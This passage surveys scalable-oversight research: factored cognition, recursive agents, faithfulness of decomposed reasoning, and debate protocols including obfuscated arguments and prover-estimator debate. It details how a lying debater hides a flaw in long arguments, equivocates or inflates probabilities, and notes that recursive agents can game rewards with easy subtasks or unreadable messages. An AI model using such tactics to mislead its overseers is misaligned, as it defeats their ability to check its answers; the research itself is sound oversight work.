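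Longer turns would help, and Shah would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes. Factored cognition doesn't require ten-minute steps. But researchers chose short steps because it is far easier to collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. Longer steps also hide more of each worker's reasoning from the supervisor.

Wentworth's startups suggest that coordination stays difficult even after most office politics has gone. Shah has a better version of Christiano's reply. In a human organisation, every employee has to learn the rules for working together, so a sophisticated system takes more effort to teach as the number of people grows. If all the workers are copies of one model, developers can spend a great deal of effort on the rules once, and every copy will have learned them. Wentworth accepted this argument but added that if so much depends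 on such rules, they should play a larger part in the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority.

Wentworth says he asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and that Christiano said he would do more foundational research. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. Wentworth sees this as Christiano carrying out that fallback plan. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the experiments changed Christiano's mind.

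### What pointers and evaluation can rescue

Ought's pointers seem to address Byrnes's complaint. A pointer is a label that lets a worker open a document only if she needs it, so nobody has to put everything into a report if the next worker can look up the original. In the subsidy example, the worker who compares the study with the survey could open both and search for their definitions of employment.

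She will do so only if it occurs to her that the definitions might differ. In Byrnes's meeting, the colleague speaks up without being asked, because she recognises the failed idea when she hears it. A pointer gives access to the facts but not that recognition. A tree could send every interim conclusion back to all the workers who had read a relevant source and ask for objections. This would be closer to a real meeting, but it would take much more work and require workers who know a good deal about the whole problem.

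Evaluation avoids more of the difficulty. A judge who could never have thought of Ramanujan's continued fraction can still calculate its first twenty digits and compare them with the number it is supposed to equal. A mismatch would refute the formula, and a match would be good evidence for it, even if the judge didn't know how it was found. So even if inventing an answer is hard to split into pieces, checking it may not be.

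But checking can also require the full context. In Ought's study of film reviews, the judges were worst at noticing missing evidence, which is hard to see when looking at only one step. The subsidy report raises the same problem because it picks one subgroup out of 200, and every sentence about that subgroup may be true. Debate has an advantage here because an opponent who has read everything can point out the omission. The judge then has to decide whether the omission matters, and she may not be able to do that without context either.

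### Language models that divide their own work

Language models have made it possible to test splitting on a larger scale. In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes how the model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing and comparing these small summaries, so they didn't have to read whole books. The book summaries were sensible, but only about 5 per cent matched the quality of summaries written by people, and they often read like a list of events. This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's argument, because the significance of a scene in chapter two may not become clear until chapter thirty.

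*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the study that combined tiny steps with voting on the Towers of Hanoi, shows how much splitting a problem can help when the pieces are known. It reports that leading reasoning models that attempt the whole puzzle at once usually succeed with up to five or six discs, and almost never with more. The divided system solved it with 20 discs, using relatively small models without special training in reasoning. Each call contained only the information needed for one move, so a long history of earlier moves could not confuse the model.

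The method works best with the smallest possible steps, which is in tension with the reply that steps may be large. If a model gets 99 per cent of single moves right, it gets 100 moves in a row right about 37 per cent of the time. Two copies would both get the whole sequence right only about 13 per cent of the time, so voting on steps that long becomes slow and takes a lot of compute. The paper also takes the definition of a step as given and leaves how to find good splits, which is what Wentworth was asking, as a separate open question.

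*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to it by training a model to decide when and how to split a task. The model writes and runs short Python programs, and one command starts a new copy of the model on a subtask it chooses. The copy starts with an empty memory, can start further copies, and returns its result to the program that called it. Long documents are stored in a variable that works much like Ought's pointers, letting the model pass parts of them to its copies. The design resembles the recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, but Gandhi and colleagues report that earlier work had struggled to gain anything from more than one level of delegation.

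Training rewards every copy in the tree by the same rule:

reward = success on its own task + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeeded)

The number λ determines how much good delegation counts. If λ is 0.4, a copy that completes its task and has three of its four subtasks succeed receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Because the rule uses the share of subtasks that succeed, a copy can't increase its reward just by creating more of them. It could still gain by choosing very easy subtasks, although the first term, which rewards completing its own task, favors subtasks that help.

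Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

- In a crafting game, the model has to make an item from parts that it may have to make first. It trained on items that required four to six levels of crafting and was then tested on items that required seven to nine.
- In a reading task, it has to gather information from transcripts of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The transcripts run to at least 55,000 tokens (word fragments), while the model could hold only 32,000 at once during training.
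- In a research task, it has to answer questions that require a chain of web searches, each depending on the one before.

The trained systems solved tasks too long for a single copy's memory and problems much harder than those in training, delegating up to ten levels deep. When subtasks could run in parallel, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent. Training was also more efficient, probably in part because a hard task produces many easier ones to learn from.

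These results support the reply that training may find ways to split problems that people would not. They also weaken Wentworth's argument from companies, since a model can practise delegation with copies of itself far more often than any manager can with employees.

But the researchers chose tasks with a known way to divide them. In the crafting game, the recipes give the tree of subtasks. A transcript can be cut into chunks and the findings combined. The questions in the research task came from following links between facts in a database, so each contained a chain of smaller questions. None of these tasks resembles Ramanujan's problem or a laser fault that calls for a new algorithm.

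### Who checks the subtasks?

The gains from recursive agents support the capability claim, that a divided system can do more than one worker alone. The oversight claim also requires that a person can tell from the pieces whether the whole is right, and this training doesn't need anyone to look at the pieces. In the crafting game, a program checks whether each subtask succeeded. For the transcripts, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the copies' work, and the final answer is compared with a known one. Where nobody can score the subtasks, the method can use the success of the whole task instead, so a subtask may earn reward even if it contributed nothing.

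The copies also don't need to communicate in a form people can follow. One reader of Goldhaber and Evans's account described the hope behind factored cognition as a system in which workers send all their messages in plain English, where the operator can see them. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, a copy may return any kind of Python object, and the model learns whatever form of communication helps it succeed. A developer could read the records of a tree ten levels deep, but the training doesn't reward the model for making them readable.

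Summarising novels came closer to testing oversight, because people did judge the pieces. They could compare two summaries of a passage while looking at the passage itself, and these comparisons were enough to train a system that produced sensible summaries of whole books. But the researchers had decided in advance how to split the books, and the model had little incentive to mislead anyone.

Readable steps help a supervisor only if they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question. In one, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single text. In the other, separate copies of the model answered the subquestions without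 seeing the original question.

To test faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning it had written. They also tried to bias the model towards a particular answer. Splitting the question made the reasoning more faithful by these measures, most of all when separate copies of the model answered the subquestions, because a copy that can't see the main question has less opportunity to slant its reply towards a conclusion already chosen. Splitting was also somewhat less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The lack of context that worries Byrnes therefore also makes the steps more trustworthy, but recursive agents are trained only for success, and nothing in that training encourages them to give up context.

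## Can a false argument hide a flaw that nobody can find?

The case for debate depends on whether a competent opponent can point to the mistake in a false argument. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested this with people arguing about physics. They found that an opponent can know an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the mistake is.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

In the set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020), two people who understood a problem well stood in for advanced AI systems. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge, who knew less physics than they did, had to work out which answer was right.

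The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a big air bubble inside floats in a container of water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It had first planned to compare debates with simpler conditions, such as showing the judge a single explanation, but a small statistical advantage would not have shown that honesty wins for a systematic reason. Barnes and colleagues describe the failures they found and the repairs they tried, but report no accuracy figures.

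At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, and nobody examined the weak point.

The team then divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made evasion harder, but the liar had other tactics. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list several of them, with the rules that the team added in response:

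| The liar's tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Make claims that are each true but misleading together | Debaters may also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Say 99.99 per cent when the honest figure is 98, and so look better 98 times out of 100 | Score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, not on how often they win |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Charge a small part of the score for choosing the next topic |
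| Change the meaning of a word when challenged | Cross-examination |

### Questioning a copy

The last tactic caused trouble in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble trapped inside the ice. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow because the air no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. No single meaning supports the whole argument, but the liar could always choose the one that supported the step being challenged. The judge couldn't just penalize vague language, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are vague too.

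Cross-examination deals with this by saving a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about what was said afterwards. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of her opponent whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, she attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the overflow. If it says yes, she attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies disagree, she shows their answers to the judge.

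Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, with a language model, developers only have to remove the later messages from its input. For human debaters, the OpenAI team suggested partners who would see only the earlier part of the debate and answer for their teammates.

The rule forces a liar to settle the details of an argument in advance. But Barnes and colleagues worried that the rule could make training unstable. A lying model would do best by giving answers that its opponent, a copy of itself, couldn't predict but its own saved copies would repeat. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

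Consistent answers also don't prove that an argument is true, because a liar who doesn't know where her argument goes wrong can answer every question about it without contradicting herself.

### A thousand steps and one mistake

This happened when Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster), which seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

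In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the flawed one.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. If Bob has no idea which, he can only challenge a step at random, and he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because he would have to guess correctly which half contains the false step ten times in a row, which has the same odds. In the earlier dispute about how many primes there are up to 16, Bob always knew which half to challenge because he could count the primes in each.

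If the judge instead rejected any long argument that Bob insisted had a mistake somewhere, Bob could lie, and Alice would lose even when all 1,000 steps were right.

Checking a sample of steps barely helps the judge tell false arguments from true ones. Suppose half of all such arguments are false, and the judge checks 100 random steps and finds nothing wrong. A false argument passes this test 90 per cent of the time, so the probability that the argument is false drops only from 50 to 47 per cent.

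Sampling works much better if a false argument has to contain many mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false step about 96 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

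### How to build an obfuscated argument

Their mathematical example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind used in cryptography. It is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. An honest debater can report the result and prove that the test is reliable.

The liar says that the number is prime. In the version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), she divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. With 1,000 ranges, at most two of these claims are false. Her opponent knows that at least one is false, but to find it he would have to locate a factor, and no known method can do that in a feasible time for numbers like this.

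Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring a number is far harder than testing whether it is prime, so nobody should expect an opponent to find the false range. The judge could then learn to distrust arguments of this form.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic, which doesn't depend on factoring. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and claims two things: "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false:

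- If A is true, "if A, then F" is false, because F is false.
- If A is false, then "A" is the false claim. In formal logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.

Alice can defend each of the two claims similarly, using a new uncertain statement for each. She then has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and after the next round she has eight. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which still only one is false, and neither debater knows which one it is.

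In physics, Alice looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She assumes the claim and moves on to another. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer. The team built such arguments for all the physics questions it studied, including one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string.

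True arguments didn't look much more reliable than false ones. The team wrote out about 30 claims for each of two honest claim trees and was still less than halfway through. The debaters' probabilities for the most detailed claims differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100 against 96 per cent, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Mathematicians have also accepted some false proofs for years, which suggests that even experts can't always recognise a bad argument by how it looks overall.

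These examples show that the problem can arise in ordinary language, but not how often it does. The team built the arguments itself and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Models might also be better than people at this kind of deception.

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to be difficult. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a judge. Similarly, an economist might be sure that a wage subsidy could not have raised employment by 30 per cent but not know which of 1,000 choices in the analysis produced that figure.

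### Why the 2018 theorem does not prevent it

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 and name the false range immediately. The extension with cross-examination needs the same assumption.

Real models don't have unlimited power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped they would develop concepts that let them find the flaw in an enormous argument without going through all of it. They later came to think this was too optimistic, because a concept that makes a question easy may not help against an argument built differently. In the factoring example, knowing how to test for primes doesn't help Bob choose a range.

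Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can run only for polynomial time, debate can establish only conclusions in the class MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may use random choices and has a small chance of error. In practice, debaters would have to be able to write out the whole argument. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of a claim even when they could never write out an argument for it that a layperson could check.

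Amplification has the same weakness. If a person splits the question about RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges, a model that answers "no factor here" every time will be right at least 998 times. The person combines the replies and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. A better split, based on the quick test, gives the right answer. But Barnes and Christiano's team points out that nobody can always tell whether a tree contains a bad split without examining the entire tree.

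Ought's induction for factored evaluation assumes, among other things, that experts can find the good answer to every subquestion if the judges reward them for it. The difficulty breaks this assumption, because an expert who can't work out which range contains a factor still can't do so when offered a reward.

### Debate that both sides can afford

One reader of *Debate update* proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts. The team replied that this was close to how it imagined running debate in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate developed a mathematical theory for this case. "Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

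The theory starts with a procedure that everyone accepts as a way of answering the question. For example, the procedure for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn is to find the studies, leave out any with clear flaws, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and the debaters have to predict what a person would say.

1. Alice follows the procedure and writes down every step, including her predictions of human judgements.
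2. Bob follows it too, and names a step that he says she got wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on. If it calls for human judgement, she asks a person once.
4. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is false, Bob can find where she departed from the procedure, because he knows what each step should produce. If the procedure has 1,000 steps, he does about 1,000 steps of work and finds the mistake every time. Alice can't make him search for a factor, because the procedure determines the steps in advance.

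The theorem covers any question that a procedure can answer in *T* steps, where each question to a person has length *l*. Apart from constant factors, the costs are:

| | Cost | If *T* is a million |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | *T* log *T* | About 20 million |
| Judge's computing time | *l* log *T* | About 20 times the length of one question |
| Human judgements | A fixed number | At most one |

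The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. This guarantees that an honest debater can win when defending a true claim (completeness) or opposing a false one (soundness).

Alice can also propose the procedure herself. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she would write a research plan, justify each part and then carry it out. Bob could dispute any step of the justification or the work.

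People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose Alice predicts that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in a study. She and Bob then draw a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to count the study as flawed with 75 per cent probability. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks many people and compares the result with her estimate. An honest defender of a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and a liar defending a false one wins at most 40 per cent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean.

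This version works well only if small errors don't add up to a different answer. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, so for a million steps, *K* has to be well below 1,000 for the protocol to save much work.

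The number of human judgements can also be large, even though it is fixed. With the constants in the paper's protocol, *K* = 1 would require about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. A more careful analysis could probably reduce this a great deal, but the theorem as stated doesn't give a practical number.

### The price of writing everything down

The main restriction is that the honest side needs an efficient procedure in which a person could check every step, and it has to write out all of the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

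A model's own reasoning may be much shorter than a version that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. A full justification of the rule might be as long as the data.

Writing out only the disputed part of an argument saves many steps, but it lets obfuscated arguments back in. Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Writing out everything would take a million steps. If Alice instead gives the short version and explains only the one step Bob names, the total is about 2,000. But Alice can then include steps that neither debater can check, such as a claim that a number has no factor in some range, and Bob no longer knows which step to name.

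The follow-up suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. He could multiply two large primes of his choosing, give the product to a fresh copy of Alice and ask which range contains a factor. He knows the factors, so he can show the judge if her answer is wrong. But this works only if Bob can produce test questions that Alice can't tell from real ones, and for some problems in cryptography, creating a question with a known answer is too hard. Alice could also reply that she doesn't know, and the researchers had no good way to prove that the test question was as hard as the real one. They left the idea unfinished, and the protocols of 2025 and 2026 instead limit how far an argument may depend on any single step.

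## Can better rules let honesty win against an equally able liar?

If a false argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, the usual rules favour the liar, because the opponent has to name the faulty step. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead ask the opponent only to estimate how likely each step is to be true. The liar then has to show that those estimates are wrong.

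### How prover-estimator debate works

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In slightly simplified form, they play as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. His reply gives a probability for each subclaim, and it also implies a probability for the claim that Alice split.
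4. If the implied probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the verdict.

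Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob assigns a higher probability to her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten steps, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have a one in ten chance of naming it. Under the new rules, he instead gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being true, which is consistent with his estimate for the claim.

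Alice has to pick a step and say whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. If she says that 90 per cent is too low and the judge checks that step, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. She could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is.

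A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other researchers, asked what happens if Alice does know. Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, so Bob can work out whatever Alice can. He would expect a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

### Why the argument must be stable

The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts everything. Suppose her claim is true, she knows the answer to every subclaim, and Bob gives the claim a probability of only 10 per cent. She says this is too low. If Bob is then truthful about the subclaims, his answers imply that the claim is almost certain, and Alice wins the difference between the two probabilities. If he isn't truthful, she picks the subclaim where he is furthest from the truth and repeats the challenge there.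 Sooner or later Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. The stakes rise each round, so her win at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

But Bob can spread a large lie across many steps. If all ten steps are true, he can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. His claim is completely wrong, but his estimate for each step is off by only ten percentage points. With 1,000 steps, each estimate would be off by a tenth of a point. A long honest argument in which every step matters therefore makes his lie almost as hard to detect as a false argument would.

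Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by requiring stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, a small chance of error in each subclaim can't create a large chance of error in the main verdict.

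For the ten-step argument, ρ is 10. A majority vote can do better, with a much lower ρ. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so to deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to give each of them about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong (17 ÷ 66). That makes ρ about 4, even though the argument has 99 parts.

### What the theorem guarantees

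The main theorem has one part for each side. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her splits are stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels. This holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256.

The other part limits what Alice can earn by giving wrong answers. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right half the time, she gets about half as much as an honest Alice would. This part doesn't require stability, so a liar gains nothing by choosing a fragile argument.

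Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim splits into few subclaims. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. For the majority vote over 99 studies, it is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the proof doesn't make that vote feasible.

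The theorem is also about averages over many questions. The rewards favour an Alice who usually answers correctly, but the judge may still pick the wrong debater on any particular question. If training reaches the equilibrium that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the share of wrong answers stays below five times a number the developer can choose. But to get at least 95 per cent right with ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice must have answerable and stable arguments for all but about one question in 25,600. This is a demanding condition for questions about policy or research.

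The proof doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy either. It constructs the strategy by adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth, and every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. So a good and reasonably small Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in this theorem. It defined stability by how likely each subclaim was given the ones before it, and that definition did not support the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version, which they co-authored.

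An early attempt to train models with these rules failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. They updated the estimator every training round and the prover every fifth round. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, rather than to the models' size.

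Their evidence for that diagnosis is limited. The Llama model had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also repeated the final check several times and took a majority vote to reflect the stability requirement, but a more reliable final check doesn't make the argument above it stable. The experiment shows that the rules are hard to implement with small models, but it doesn't test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

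### Replacing probabilities with a random check

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same stable arguments but gives Bob a simpler job. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. If her answers don't lead to her claim under the rule, she loses at once.

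Bob wins if he can show that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, the judge decides whether Alice's answer is right.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption in the wage subsidy report by saying that two thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. If most papers actually don't, she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks at random from the papers she says support the assumption, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one she lied about.

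If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misdescribed paper makes her claim false. A random check among the 50 might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. If the rules limit sensitivity to 4, Bob can object to the split and win without checking anything.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that turns out to be the same as ρ. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit into the argument without using any subclaim more than once, when fractions of a block are allowed. Formally, it is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under limits that are also sums:

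ρ = the largest possible total of the weights *w*(B) over all sensitive blocks B, where

- no weight is negative, and
- for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

If 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If 66 support it, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66 papers. The 66 papers can carry a total weight of 66, and each block uses at least 17 times its own weight, so ρ is 66 ÷ 17, or about 3.9.

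Bob's probabilities come from a second linear program, which gives weights to the subclaims instead of the blocks. It makes the total weight as small as possible while keeping the weight of every sensitive block at 1 or more. The smallest possible total is again ρ. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them reverses the verdict. They hold at least 1 of the total weight of ρ, so if Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he hits a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

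For a majority vote, these weights are easy to find because all the supporting papers are interchangeable. For less regular rules, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, so the calculation can become large.

### How much checking does this save?

The chance of catching Alice shrinks with each level, because Bob has to hit a lie every time. With *d* levels, it is at least 1 in ρ^*d*. If each claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels, the whole tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions. The two cases then compare as follows:

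| | About 66 of 99 support each claim | 50 of 99 support each claim |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | About 4 | 50 |
| Guaranteed chance that one debate exposes a false claim | 1 in 64 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Debates needed to expose it with 99 per cent probability | About 293 | About 576,000 |

In general, Li and colleagues' method needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^*d* × log *n*, where *n* is the size of the question, to make the chance of missing a false claim very small. The judge gives one verdict per debate, so about 293 verdicts replace 970,299 in the first case. In the second case, repeated random checking would save little.

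A model still learns very little from a single debate, because a lying Alice can win up to 63 of every 64 debates even with ρ = 4. The method works because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that she is lying or lacks such an argument.

This makes the judge's accuracy very important. If the judge erred at random on 1 per cent of the final questions, an honest Alice would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss. Developers could tolerate a few losses and run more debates to tell honest records from dishonest ones. But the proof treats the human verdict on each small question as correct by definition, so it doesn't cover judges who make mistakes.

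### A strategy that works against every opponent

Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. Bob has a winning strategy only once Alice's strategy is fixed, and if hers changes, his can be completely different. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

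In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Bob follows the same strategy against every Alice, and an honest Alice wins against every Bob. Li and colleagues expect this guarantee to make training much more stable. The guarantee also holds for each individual question rather than on average.

Their confidence in training is reasonable, since Bob no longer has to adapt to a target that keeps changing. A fixed program that solves the linear program and draws a random number could even perform most of his role. But nobody had tested the protocol on language models when they published it, and Alice still has to learn her side from rewards that rarely differ between a lie and the truth.

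### Could another protocol need fewer human verdicts?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who can see Alice's entire tree, question her freely, and choose each question for people based on the previous answers. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* human verdicts to be right 99 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 verdicts.

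To see why, suppose a tree's claim is true and a checker asks only a few questions. The claim would be false if people answered some set of final questions differently, and the checker is unlikely to ask about any question in that set. The checker would therefore usually see the same things whether the claim was true or false.

The result depends on treating human judgement as a black box. Shamir's method looks inside a mathematical problem, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because that would require something like its source code. Weaker assumptions might be enough. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that uses a single prover and no opponent. One of its methods requires people's answers to follow a certain algebraic pattern, and the lower bound doesn't apply to that case.

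The proof also assumes that all the final questions are different. If they were all the same, one verdict would answer them all. The bound applies to a given way of splitting the claim, so Alice may be able to lower it by finding a more stable split.

### Which real arguments are stable?

Conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence tend to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give empirical science and legal argument as examples. They also describe a programmer defending a large code change. If she supplies enough tests, her case can hold up despite doubts about any one of them. The wage subsidy report's conclusion would be stable in this way if a dozen good studies supported it and it would still hold without three or four of them.

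Long proofs are at the other extreme, because one false step invalidates them. So are many everyday arguments that combine necessary conditions. For example, an argument that a subsidy raised employment fails if the firms aren't comparable, the employment figures are inaccurate or another policy changed at the same time. With three conditions, ρ is only 3, but with several hundred the method saves nothing.

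The 2025 paper's technical work impressed Beth Barnes, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem of hidden flaws is. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The difficulty was defeating liars without also rejecting honest arguments of the same kind, and the new rules still reject honest arguments that are unstable.

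Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case for debate, thought most people who knew about the problem should revise their views more than that. The new work shows that hidden flaws need not let liars win, so the only remaining problem is that some honest arguments are lost. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. The practical disagreement is about how often an honest debater can find a stable argument, which neither theorem establishes.

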